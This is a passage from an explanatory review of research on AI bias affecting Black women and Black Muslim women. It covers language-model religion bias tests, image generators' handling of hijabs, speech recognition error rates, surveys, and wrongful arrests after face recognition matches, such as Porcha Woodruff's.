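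These results seem to contradict the paired-profile test, but the two studies used models of different ages and tested different judgements, one about college and the other about punishment. Adamczyk and colleagues included a disciplinary scenario, but their main text does not give its results by race and gender. They also stated race explicitly, as the direct ratings did, and GPT-4o had treated Black girls favourably when the question named their race.

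Class may also explain part of the contrast. In graduation planning, a "low-income" label alone lowered a student's rating by 0.59 points, more than any effect the team reports for race when the model had equally little information. A model could favour a girl labelled "African American female" and still penalise one called Latasha because it associates her name with poverty. Testing this would require giving the same newer models both names and labels, and stating the family's income in half of the cases.

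## Tests that add religion: Muslim women and Black Muslim women

Researchers have tested language models for bias against Muslims since 2021, but most of their prompts leave out race and gender. A few studies combine religion with either race or gender. The evidence on Black Muslim women and girls comes mainly from a workshop with five teenagers, so nobody can yet say whether AI systems treat them worse than other Black women. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) describes religious bias in language models as significantly understudied.

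### GPT-3 and the violent Muslim

The best-known test used OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, without the post-training that later chatbots received. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the model the words "Two Muslims walked into a" and had it continue the sentence 100 times. They counted a continuation as violent if it contained a word from a fixed list, such as "kill" or "bomb", and 66 of the 100 did. The next highest rate was about 15%, for Christians.

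Changing the sentence to say that the two Muslims walked into a mosque "to worship peacefully" did not stop the violent stories. Adding a short sentence of praise before the prompt, such as "Muslims are hard-working", worked better. Across 500 prompts using 50 positive adjectives, the violent share fell to 46%. In another 120 prompts using the six best adjectives, it fell to 20%, still above the rate for Christians. "Calm" made little difference, while "luxurious" worked well because it turned the stories towards money. The adjectives seem to have changed the subject of the stories without removing the association between Muslims and violence.

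The word list was crude and included "shot", so one of the paper's examples, a story in which two Muslims order "two shots of vodka", would count as violent. But the same list was used for every faith, and such errors are unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 points.

The prompt also gives no gender, which is a bigger problem for the study of women. If GPT-3 mostly wrote about men, the 66% may be a poor guide to how it portrays Muslim women. In a part of the study that did involve women, Abid and colleagues had GPT-3 expand short captions of stock photographs into longer stories. Captions of pictures of Muslim women tended to produce more biased and less coherent stories, particularly when they mentioned a headscarf. In one biased story, a shopkeeper hopes customers will not realise that the shop is "a retail terrorist cell". The paper gives examples but no count, and it does not compare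 these stories with ones about Muslim men.

### Re-tests on later models

OpenAI then used human ratings to train InstructGPT, a less toxic version. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) repeated the test on InstructGPT with a stricter count that separated out stories in which the Muslim character did not commit the violence. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) report in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* that two repeats of the test on InstructGPT produced few violent continuations and showed only a weak bias against Muslims.

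The improvement depended on the wording of the prompt. Hemmatian and colleagues compared 1,200 InstructGPT continuations that used a label such as "Muslims" with 960 that used made-up names common in each religion. Continuations were violent several times as often with names as with labels, and the rate was still highest for Muslims. ChatGPT produced about as much violence as InstructGPT when the prompt used names, but its bias was many times stronger when the prompt used the label. That bias was still weaker than GPT-3's, partly because of the stricter count.

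Hemmatian and colleagues conclude that further development undid some of the earlier correction. They let the models write at full length, so a wordier model had more chances to introduce violence. That could raise ChatGPT's rates of violent content for every faith but would not by itself explain a wider gap between faiths.

There is less evidence on newer models than there appears to be. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a test of six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, with 1,200 prompts in five versions each: Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu and secular. Some prompts ask for a decision on a loan, a job application or a post that a platform might remove. The abstract presents large biases as findings, but according to the limitations section the numerical results are placeholders, so they are not fit to cite until the real results appear.

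*When Personalization Becomes Bias* (Khan, Umer and colleagues, 2026) does report results, though on a milder problem. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for advice on buying shares, a house or life insurance, and varied the stated religion of the adviser and the client. They collected 432 answers, three for each combination of model, religious pairing and decision. They judged religious bias by tone and references to faith, not by the substance of the advice, and found only 12% to 18% of the answers free of it. Some of those references are unsurprising, since most prompts mentioned religion. The study did not vary race or gender.

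### Religion combined with gender or race

The largest test of religion and gender together comes from South Asia. In *Purdah and Patriarchy*, Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025) had one model, mT0-xxl, write stories, to-do lists and descriptions of hobbies in ten languages. They combined two religions (Hindu and Muslim), two genders, four marital statuses and three numbers of children into 48 identities, with 2,100 texts for each. They then searched for 923 words that research on the region links to stereotypes, such as "housewife", giving more weight to words that were frequent in texts about one identity and rare elsewhere.

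The gaps were widest in to-do lists in Hindi, Urdu and four related languages. The average score was 0.307 for women and 0.043 for men; it was 0.202 for Hindus and 0.153 for Muslims. Hindu women scored highest. Rinki and colleagues contrast this with English-language findings of greater bias against Muslims.

That ranking could arise without any interaction between religion and gender. If the religious gap of 0.049 were the same for women and men, adding the separate effects would give scores of about 0.33 for Hindu women and 0.28 for Muslim women. Rinki and colleagues report the averages for gender and religion but do not test whether the combined scores differ from these sums. A high score also does not necessarily mean hostility, because the word list includes praise. The model associated Hindu women with "housewife", Muslim women with "chore" and single Muslim mothers with "isolate".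 A test for violent words could rank the same groups differently.

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, crossed gender with race and put "Muslim" on the list of races. They gave 14 models 100 everyday moral dilemmas in which one of two choices benefits the person described. Each model first decided without knowing who the person was. It then decided again, either with the person's identity stated or after working the identity out from a logic puzzle. The score is the rate at which learning the identity turned decisions in the person's favour, minus the rate at which it turned them against the person. These are the averages for the 13 models that answered often enough to score, in percentage points:

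| Group | Identity stated | Identity hidden in a hard puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +2.8 | −0.9 |
| Men | +0.5 | −2.7 |
| Black people | +1.9 | −1.4 |
| Muslims | +2.2 | −0.9 |
| Hispanic people | −0.1 | −5.1 |
| White people | +2.8 | −0.1 |

The models were somewhat less favourable to every group when they had to infer the identity. This fits the earlier finding that InstructGPT handled the word "Muslim" more carefully than Muslim names. But GPT-4o's score for women rose from −1.1 to +6.8, so the pattern does not hold for every model. In the smaller models, having to solve the puzzle accounted for most of the change.

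The study design includes no Black Muslim women, because each person gets one label from a list where "Black" and "Muslim" are alternatives. Shafiei and colleagues acknowledge that this conflates two kinds of identity and say they followed the labels in existing tests. Three genders and five "races" make 15 combinations, with about 80 cases of each per model, so only a very large interaction between gender and race would stand out from chance. The main results treat gender and race separately and do not show whether Muslim women fared worse than the gender and race effects combined would predict.

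Other studies also treat race and religion separately. *Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025) ranks the groups that language models are most biased against in several regions. For the Arab world, "Black" ranks second among ethnicities and "Sunni" second among religions, but neither list has an entry for Black Sunni women. *Language Agents for Detecting Implicit Stereotypes in Text-to-image Models at Scale* (2023) found that prompts about violence often produced pictures of African or Latino people when the results were sorted by race, and of Muslims when they were sorted by religion, but these may or may not be the same pictures.

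Arimanda and Muthiah's 2026 experiment collected 25 answers from each model for each of six personas, none of which had a stated religion.

### The hijab in generated pictures

For *Grillz on a hijabi*, Solyst, Fong and colleagues (2025) ran a three-day fashion workshop at a community centre in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. They set out to recruit Black girls, and all five who enrolled happened to be Muslim. The girls, aged 14 to 18, designed clothing collections, mainly with ChatGPT.

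Most of the women in the girls' pictures had light skin unless the girls asked for something else. One girl, who wanted a red gothic dress, added "modest" to her prompt, then "poc" (person of colour), and finally "hijab". The last addition produced a modest dress, but she complained that the women still had white skin. Another girl learned to write "brown-skinned hijabi girls".

ChatGPT also got the clothes wrong. It drew a hijab with a fringe of hair showing, and abayas (long, loose robes) that were sheer or exposed the chest. One girl tried several times to generate a woman in a hijab wearing black grillz, the decorative tooth covers popular in hip-hop fashion, but ChatGPT kept giving the woman dark lipstick. She and others eventually got the images they wanted, but only with long, precise prompts.

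Solyst and colleagues analysed 131 pictures for themes and did not calculate how often each problem occurred. They had no comparison group, but the failures suggest what one might have shown. Light skin by default is a problem for any Black girl, and hair showing under a hijab is a problem for anyone who wears one. These girls had to correct both, which looks more like two separate problems added together than a new one. The grillz are the best candidate for a new problem, because the difficulty was in combining Muslim dress with a style that Black Americans made popular.

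Photo-editing software can remove a real hijab. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading pictures of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with invented hair, and the other three were inconsistent, sometimes keeping a distorted part of it. Moazzam, a legal scholar, describes the same kind of failure in an interview carried by Practice Source, and noticed that some apps asked whether to keep a user's glasses but none asked about the hijab. This is erasure in the narrower sense of giving a group the appearance of a dominant one. The letter counts results by service, so it does not show whether they differed for Black women.

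Generators may also add religious or traditional dress that nobody requested. When Alsudais asked for people of different nationalities, one model often rewrote the prompt before generating an image. The word "traditional" appeared in the rewritten prompts for 50.3% of the pictures that showed traditional dress and 16.6% of the others. A headscarf could therefore come from the rewriting step as well as from the training pictures. But Alsudais's prompts named nationalities, not religions. None of these studies tested repeated prompts for "a Muslim woman" and counted the headscarves and skin tones in the results, though this would be simple to do.

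### Head coverings and face recognition

Hardly anyone has measured whether face recognition works less well for women in headscarves. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022), a review of what makes a usable face photograph, found no studies of the question. According to the review, a scarf covering only the hair should make almost no difference, while one that hides the eyebrows or cheeks, or casts a dark shadow on the face, could cause errors. International standards for identity photographs allow head coverings for religious reasons.

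*Two-Factor Authentication Smart Entryway Using Modified LBPH Algorithm* (2025) reports results from a door-entry system tested on three users. The standard model recognised a user with a head covering with 45% confidence and one without with 51%. A model for partly covered faces recognised them with 55% and 48% confidence, respectively. With so few users, one of whom scored 34% on the standard model, ordinary differences between faces could explain all of these gaps.

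Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2024), in *Fairness Under Cover*, added artificial coverings to photographs of faces and found that error rates then varied more between racial groups. A scarf that hides part of the face might have a similar effect, so accuracy could fall more for a Black woman who wears one than for a white woman who does. This is a guess about headscarves, because the results are for coverings in general.

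### Why Black Muslim women are missing

Interviews do little to fill the gap. For *Asymmetries in Online Job-Seeking*, Afnan, Rabaan and colleagues interviewed 20 Muslim American women of colour about how they thought employers used digital hiring tools, but that group is much broader than Black Muslim women. For *Navigating Coded Spaces*, Barrow (2024) interviewed six Black Muslim women in Britain about race, gender and religion in the places they use. The thesis also draws on digital media, but its subject is the women's experience of British life, not the output of AI systems. None of this work documents a case in which an AI system misidentified or rejected a particular Black Muslim woman.

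One reason for the shortage is that researchers often use names to signal identity, and a name rarely signals both race and religion clearly. Shieh and colleagues, for example, counted Aisha as a mostly Black name in their study of generated stories, but it is also common among Muslims around the world. Some of what looks like bias against Black women could therefore be bias against Muslims.

Missing records are another reason. The US census, the usual baseline for American studies, does not collect data on religion, so researchers cannot use it to estimate what share of Black Muslim women to expect in a set of stories or pictures. The test of British police software has no published results by religion either.

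Tests of language models can avoid these obstacles. A researcher could write one job application in eight versions, describing the applicant as Black or white, Muslim or Christian, and a woman or a man, and run each version thousands of times. Stating these identities outright may make a model's responses more cautious than they would be for a real applicant, so a second round could convey religion through volunteer work at a mosque or church. Tests of face recognition would need new photographs, ideally of the same Black and white women with and without a headscarf, under the same light.

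## Surveys and interviews with Black women and girls

Surveys and interviews can reveal harms that error rates miss, such as when a woman stops dictating messages because her phone keeps getting her sister's name wrong. Self-reports are good evidence of what people experienced, what they avoid and how they cope. They are weaker evidence of cause, because users cannot see how a system reached its output. They also cannot show how common a harm is unless respondents resemble the wider population, and most of the studies described here relied on small groups of volunteers.

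### What girls say about other users

*I Was Scared to Post Myself* (Henderson, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the racism and sexism that Black girls face online. The team, led from the University of California, Los Angeles, held individual online interviews with 41 Black girls and non-binary teenagers in the United States, aged 14 to 18, and presented the study in January 2026.

The abuse commonly came from schoolmates. After one 17-year-old said in class that she wanted to play basketball, a classmate posted that an "ugly" girl wanted to play a boys' sport. Another girl posted a full-length picture of herself for the first time, in a pink dress, and commenters mocked her stomach and asked if she was pregnant. She felt her eating disorder coming back, deleted the picture and made her account private for a while. An 18-year-old said that people sexualise Black girls whose bodies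 develop early. This resembles the adultification bias that the Georgetown survey found in adults.

The study's published summary attributes the abuse to peers and strangers and does not mention algorithms. Ranking software could have played a part, for instance by showing the picture of the dress to strangers or by moving cruel comments to the top because they drew replies. The girl who posted the picture could not have known, and only the platform's records could show whether this happened. The study is evidence of misogynoir among users and of girls withdrawing from view because of it, but it does not establish an algorithmic harm.

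### Speech recognition errors

With speech recognition, researchers can check users' complaints against measurements, because anyone can compare a transcript with the recording. The usual measure is:

**word error rate = (words substituted + words left out + words added) ÷ words actually spoken**

If a woman says "remind me to call Keisha at noon" and her phone transcribes it as "remind me to call Asia at new", two of the seven words are wrong, an error rate of 29%.

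Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 clips from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip. The average error rates across the five companies were:

| Speakers | Word error rate |
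|---|---|
| Black men | 41% |
| Black women | 30% |
| White men | 21% |
| White women | 17% |

Black women had fewer errors than the separate effects of race and gender would predict, with an interaction effect of (30 − 17) − (41 − 21), or −7 percentage points. They still had far more errors than white women or white men.

Black men have the highest error rate here, as the subordinate male target hypothesis would predict, but the reason probably has little to do with rivalry over status. Many Black Americans speak, to varying degrees, African American English, a variety with its own regular grammar and pronunciation. In a sample of 150 clips, Koenecke and colleagues counted about 13 of its features per 100 words from men and about 10 from women. Clips with more of these features tended to have more errors. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used the fewest, and their typical error rate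 was close to that of the white speakers. The 30% average for Black women may therefore overstate the problem for some and understate it for others.

The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues attributed it to the part of the software that interprets sounds, not the part that predicts words. But the recordings of Black and white speakers came from different collections of interviews, so differences in recording quality could also have contributed. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reduced that problem by using speakers from one region who read the same word lists under similar recording conditions. The 2022 versions of four commercial products had average error rates of 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, although IBM's product showed no gap.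 Each group had four speakers, and the results for Black women come from two people.

Newer speech recognition software makes fewer mistakes, but a racial gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine downloadable models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine, and the gap with white speakers was statistically significant in eight. The most accurate model got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers, a ratio of about three. In a 2020 test, Black speakers had a much higher average error rate, 35%, but the ratio was less than two. The two tests used different kinds of speech, so they do not show that the ratio has grown. People also tend to use less dialect when they read aloud, so errors could be more frequent in conversation.

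All nine models made more errors transcribing men than women on those recordings, but the published results do not divide Black speakers by gender. A second collection of recordings showed almost no gender gap. An earlier study led by Camille Harris had people read podcast transcripts in several dialects, and minority men's speech was transcribed least accurately, according to Georgia Tech (2024). Harris's study therefore adds to the evidence from the 2020 study that Black women's speech is transcribed more accurately than Black men's.

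Larger models may not solve the rest of the problem. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) tested five models on recordings of 223 Black speakers, 110 of them women. It examined two features of African American English: leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", and shortening the end of a word, as in "tes" for "test". A missing verb raised the error rate across the utterance, while a shortened ending mostly affected the word itself. Larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the extra errors linked to either feature. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and found that the gap between standard and minority accents had narrowed reliably in only two of eight datasets. It covered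 regional and second-language accents, so its result is only indirect evidence about African American English.

### Changing one's voice for a machine

*I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) asked 30 Black Americans to keep a two-week diary of their use of voice technology, including short videos. Such diaries can show how people respond when a device keeps mishearing them, which error rates do not measure.

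Twenty-eight participants said they had changed how they spoke so that a device would understand them. Errors left 23 frustrated, 15 angry and 10 anxious. A young woman from Baltimore said the technology did not feel inclusive "when I have to change how I speak and who I am". Another, from Texas, said she got different results when she did not use her dialect, which fits what Koenecke and colleagues measured.

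The figure of 28 out of 30 is not an estimate for Black Americans in general, because the researchers chose people who already used voice technology regularly, had trouble with it and thought their way of speaking was the reason. This excluded people who had no trouble or had given up. The study also had no white comparison group, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a phone may call the wrong contact for anyone. They did not report results by gender.

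Even in this group, people disagreed about the cause. Fifteen of 28 agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology did not understand people of their race, and nine disagreed. According to the paper's discussion, participants blamed their race rather than the system, but in its results most blamed the technology and only five blamed how they had spoken.

When Black women change their voices so that devices understand them, they can hide the problem from the companies that could fix it. If a woman speaks more formally to her phone, the company's records show a successful command but not her extra effort. Researchers at Howard University found that existing speech data contained little natural African American English, partly because Black users had learned to change their voices. A system trained on such recordings would have few examples of the speech it handles worst.

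In June 2025 Howard University announced that Project Elevate Black Voices, its partnership with Google, had collected more than 600 hours of speech from 32 states. The team held community events in several cities, then invited people to record themselves over three weeks. Howard owns the recordings and at first offered them only to researchers at historically Black colleges and universities, but Google can use them to improve its products. Google acknowledged in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* that its own research had also found that Black Americans often had a worse experience than white speakers.

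Hill reported in *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices* (October 2026) that Howard and Google were using the dataset to improve speech recognition. The 2025 announcement gives the dataset's size but no error rates. To show that the recordings help Black women, the partners would need to compare error rates before and after training for women whose voices were not in the training data, and report those rates separately from men's.

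### Creators who suspect suppression

Camille Harris also interviewed Black creators on TikTok for a 2023 paper. One thought the company had "a vendetta against Black creators", a phrase that appears in the paper's title. Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026) cite the paper in *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* as evidence of pessimism about algorithmic fairness on online platforms.

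A creator whose video gets 2,000 views instead of her usual 20,000 cannot see why. A filter may have wrongly flagged it as hate speech. The first few hundred viewers may have scrolled past, which would lead the software to show it to fewer people. If some of them scrolled past because she was Black, their prejudice would have affected what other people were shown, as may have happened with clicks on "arrested?" in Google's advertising system. Or the video may have been less interesting than her others.

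Mozilla Foundation's *Systemic Enactments of Algorithmic Discrimination* describes hypothetical errors by a content filter. In one scenario, a Black woman shares a picture of a Black Lives Matter protest and the software labels it hate speech. In another, it flags harmless slang because its designers had standard English in mind. There is evidence that such errors can happen. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that programs trained on common collections of offensive posts were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when the users were Black. They tested research programs, so the result makes wrongful flagging by platforms plausible but doesn't show how often it happens.

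The Markup found that Google stopped advertisers from using terms such as "Black girls matter" to search for videos. That block could reduce a creator's income, but it is not evidence that fewer people saw her videos.

In May 2020 TikTok displayed zero views for #BlackLivesMatter, and many users concluded that the company was censoring the protests. TikTok apologised and said a display fault had affected hashtags at random. The users were right that the count showed zero, but this did not prove suppression.

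A better test would have Black and white women post videos with the same script, from new accounts, at the same times, and repeat this with many creators. A consistent gap in views would show unequal reach. Researchers would still need the platform's internal records of how many people it offered each video to in order to separate its decisions from viewers' choices.

### Trust

In February and March 2025, researchers at Hunter College in New York and a student at the Marlborough School surveyed 58 Black women about AI. Guillemet and Korpan (2025), in *Beyond the blank slate*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, reported the preliminary results:

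| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Impressed by what AI can do | 94% |
| AI has many beneficial uses | 81% |
| Want to use AI in their job | 73% |
| AI does not make them feel safe | 69% |
| AI is used to spy on people | 67% |
| Anxious about AI's future use | 53% |
| Support police use of AI | 15% |
| Organisations use AI ethically | 6% |

Most of these women were interested in the technology but distrusted the institutions that use it. Women who reported harm from institutions, particularly the police and organisations that collect data, were much more likely to distrust AI. Guillemet and Korpan treat past harm as a source of the distrust. That is reasonable, but the survey measured both at once, and people who distrust institutions may also be more likely to describe an experience as harmful.

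The team recruited respondents through community and personal networks, so the percentages cannot be generalized to all Black women. Some percentages, including the 94% and the 6%, do not match any whole number of people out of 58, so fewer women probably answered those questions. The survey found no significant link between age and negative views of AI, but a sample of 58 would usually miss any correlation weaker than about 0.26. The sample is too small to support the commentary's suggestion that the industry's focus on younger users might be misplaced.

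A representative survey would need a large sample to give precise figures for Black women. A random sample of 1,000 Americans would include about 70 Black women, and a result of 50% among them would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 400 Black women, which would mean surveying more than 5,000 Americans or recruiting additional Black women. Combining Black women with Black men, or with women of other races, would reduce the margin of error, but the result would no longer be specific to Black women.

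In their August 2026 analysis, Smith and colleagues compared 91 computing papers with 28 public texts, such as news articles, opinion pieces and policy reports, about generative AI and Black communities. They found that researchers had consulted Black people about their needs in only four of the papers, including the one on the fashion workshop with five Black Muslim girls.

The two sets of writing also differed on causes and remedies. Of the 28 public texts, 25 cited systemic bias as a cause of harm and 13 called for regulation. Of the papers, 55 cited training data as a cause, 30 gave no cause, and 78 proposed technical improvements as the remedy. Smith and colleagues write that no paper recommended regulation, but their table lists five that did.

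They see the difference as a sign that researchers treat Blackness as something to measure and correct, and neglect what Black people know. But part of the difference may arise because they searched computing databases, which leave out much of social science, and because there is less reason to propose a law in a paper that tests a model than in a policy report. The public texts also don't necessarily represent Black women's opinions, since their sources include business publications such as Forbes and the consulting firm McKinsey. The count of four papers is more telling, because computing researchers could have interviewed Black women before deciding which harms to test for.

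## Case reports of misidentification, fabricated images and digital blackface

Someone who sues the police can obtain search logs, videos and sworn testimony, while a TikTok creator whose views collapse can only guess at the cause. Case reports that draw on such records can trace, decision by decision, how a software error led to harm. The blame varies by case. Software can mistake one Black woman for another without anyone intending it, but a person can also use software that works perfectly to make an image that demeans a Black woman.

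### Porcha Woodruff's arrest

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, a 32-year-old Black woman who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking. Her case has the fullest record, and most of the details come from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), which ended her lawsuit.

On 29 January 2023, a man told police that a gunman had taken his car, phone and wallet shortly after he dropped off a woman he had met that day. The next day, a woman handed in the phone at a petrol station. The investigating officer, LaShauntia Oliver, watched the station's security video, thought the woman fitted the victim's description, and sent stills to the department's intelligence unit for a face recognition search.

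The stills were low quality, and the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The software returned 73 similar faces as candidates. An investigator narrowed these down to Woodruff. A second analyst reviewed the choice, and a manager confirmed it. The court found no evidence of how the investigator had ruled out the other 72.

By then, both the victim and the man officers caught driving the stolen car had also told the police that the woman was called Trinidad. The man added that he and she were Facebook friends. Looking through his Facebook friends might have led the police to her, or at least raised doubts about Woodruff.

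On 3 February another detective showed the victim six photographs. Woodruff's was a 2015 mug shot, not the picture the search had found. The victim picked her, explaining that he had spent hours with the woman. Oliver requested an arrest warrant the next day. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate each approved it.

According to the lawsuit, as described in *‘It’s deeply concerning’* (Cappelletti, 2023), six officers came to Woodruff's home on 16 February while she was getting her two children ready for school. When Oliver saw her at the detention centre, she realised at once that Woodruff was the wrong woman. Unlike the woman in the video, Woodruff was heavily pregnant and had a large rose tattoo on her right arm. Oliver testified that a superior told her to keep the questioning short, and that she could not disregard a valid warrant. She also told the magistrate about the mistake.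 The magistrate set a personal bond of $100,000, so Woodruff could leave without paying anything in advance. She got out at 7 p.m., after about ten hours, and went to hospital with contractions.

The charge remained in place for another 19 days, until 7 March. Oliver said she told the prosecutor about the mistake on 17 February, but the following day she requested a warrant for Woodruff's phone records. The request stated that there was probable cause and did not mention the pregnancy. A judge signed the warrant, but the police never used it. At a hearing on 27 February, a different prosecutor said he had no information about a mistake. Cappelletti reports that, according to the lawsuit, the charge was dropped for insufficient evidence, while the prosecutor's office said that the victim had not come to court and maintained that the warrant had been appropriate.

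### Why the witness did not catch the error

Detroit's police leaders defended the software and blamed the way a detective had handled the line-up, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The ACLU's *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2024), which summarises the group's brief in the case, argues that the line-up and the search cannot be separated, because when a search turns up a lookalike instead of the right person, the police place that lookalike in a line-up among people who resemble the suspect less. On this argument, the line-up was not an independent check on the software, even though the victim had seen the suspect.

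A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of the leads from face searches are correct, and that witnesses pick the culprit 80% of the time when she is in the line-up. If they pick an innocent suspect only 10% of the time, a positive identification is right in 80 of 90 cases, or 89%. If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike and witnesses pick her 60% of the time, a positive identification is right in only 80 of 140 cases, or 57%. A witness with a good memory may even choose the lookalike more often than someone picking at random from the six pictures.

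Detroit police now need independent evidence beyond a face search and a line-up before they can seek an arrest warrant. The city also settled with Robert Williams, a Black man whom its officers wrongly arrested for shoplifting in 2020. The June 2024 settlement prohibits arrests based solely on face recognition and requires training for four years, according to Acker and O'Hara (2023) in *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

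### Why Woodruff lost her lawsuit

Woodruff sued the city and Oliver in August 2023. Both sides agreed in November 2024 to drop the city from the case, and Judge Judith Levy dismissed the claims against Oliver on 5 August 2025. Levy called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons" but held that Woodruff's arguments could not succeed under current law.

The ruling depended on what Oliver knew when she requested the warrant. An officer can usually rely on a warrant that a magistrate has approved. To win, Woodruff had to show that Oliver deliberately or recklessly misstated or omitted something essential to probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a person has committed a crime.

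Woodruff's side pointed to three omissions from the request. It did not say that the line-up photograph was eight years old, but another detective had chosen the photograph and nothing showed that Oliver knew its age. It also did not mention a tattoo that was listed in Woodruff's criminal record but not visible in the video. Levy thought this omission might have been negligent, but not reckless, since the record gave neither the tattoo's size nor its exact position. The request also left out Woodruff's pregnancy, but there was no sign that Oliver had known about it. Woodruff replied that a short drive to her house would have revealed it. Levy found no applicable law that required Oliver to investigate further when she knew of no evidence of innocence.

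This reasoning gives an officer little legal incentive to check. Oliver was not liable because she had not looked, but she might have been if she had visited the house and then left the pregnancy out of her request.

Levy did not decide whether the face search had tainted the line-up and left the police without probable cause. The ACLU had raised that argument, but Woodruff's side told the court that it was not adopting the argument, and courts usually rule only on what the parties argue. Levy discussed the ACLU's evidence at length and with some sympathy. She added that Oliver would probably have had immunity anyway, because officers could not have learned from any earlier case that such a warrant could be unlawful.

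Woodruff's lawyer, Ivan Land, said that Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling but that the two sides did not agree. Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* reported that he planned to appeal, while the Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman* reported that an appeal was already under way. No appeal ruling has been reported.

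Tests have found higher rates of false matches for Black women, so bias in the software plausibly contributed to Woodruff's arrest, but neither the arrest nor the ruling establishes this. Nobody tested whether a similarly blurred still of a white woman in a hat would also have produced 73 candidates, none of them the right person, and it could have.

### A different ruling in Kentucky

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar suit go ahead. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail after a detective in Florence linked him to a forged cheque in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused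 the detective immunity at this stage, and saw good reason to believe that a fuller account of how the detective had identified Osorio would have prevented the warrant.

The newsletter Uniting Now (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* that the software had suggested two people, Osorio and a man with a different name on Facebook. It also reports that, according to the lawsuit, Osorio and the suspect have little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair.

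The ruling would not necessarily have helped Woodruff. Osorio alleges that the detective had only the match, whereas Oliver also had a witness. Whether the ruling would have helped depends on whether a witness who picks the software's lookalike out of a line-up has corroborated the match, a question Levy left open. The two cases had also reached different stages. Meredith was deciding only whether Osorio's allegations, if true, would be enough for the case to continue, while Levy was considering the evidence. The detective in Osorio's case denies wrongdoing.

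### How an error becomes months in jail

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent much longer in custody than Woodruff's ten hours. Police arrested her in July 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, according to her lawsuit. She got out on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee during the thefts.

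ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) gives Lipps's account. The thief had used a fake identity card. An investigator in West Fargo ran the photograph on the card through face recognition software, which matched it to a picture of Lipps on social media. A detective in neighbouring Fargo then obtained the warrant. According to the lawsuit, the woman in the banks' security videos had a different build, face and tattoos from Lipps.

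That detail means the police could have been wrong about who committed the crime even if the software matched the photograph correctly. If the thief had put someone else's face on the card, a perfect match would have identified the person in the photograph, not the thief.

The match was also only part of the reason for her detention. Lipps spent several months in a Tennessee jail while authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. The North Dakota court set her bail at $100,000, the same as Woodruff's, but Lipps had to pay to get out and could not. She says she lost her home, car and belongings, and in September 2026 she sued for $10 million.

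Her claims, as ABC News reports them, allege careless policing and poor training but not racial discrimination. The case is a useful comparison because it shows that much of the damage from a false match depends on bail, extradition and how quickly someone in authority admits the mistake, none of which a test of the software would measure. A Black woman with a probation record and no savings could have lost far more than Woodruff did from the same 73 candidate matches.

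### LaDonna Crutchfield and a disputed search

On 23 January 2024, six Detroit police officers arrested LaDonna Crutchfield, a mother of three, over a shooting in which she had no part. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit alleges incorrect facial recognition led to woman’s arrest in Detroit* (2025) describes her claim that facial recognition software misidentified her. The police admit that they arrested the wrong woman but deny using facial recognition.

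In WXYZ's *DPD denies use of facial recognition as woman sues department*, an assistant police chief says that a partial number plate led officers to a house on the city's east side, and from there to Crutchfield, whom they then compared by eye with an image from a video. Her lawyer, who also represented Woodruff, suspects that police ran a facial recognition search. The police records he obtained were partly blacked out, but an officer's statement mentions a database and video from Green Light, the city's network of cameras at private businesses. The database could just as well have been one of names or number plates.

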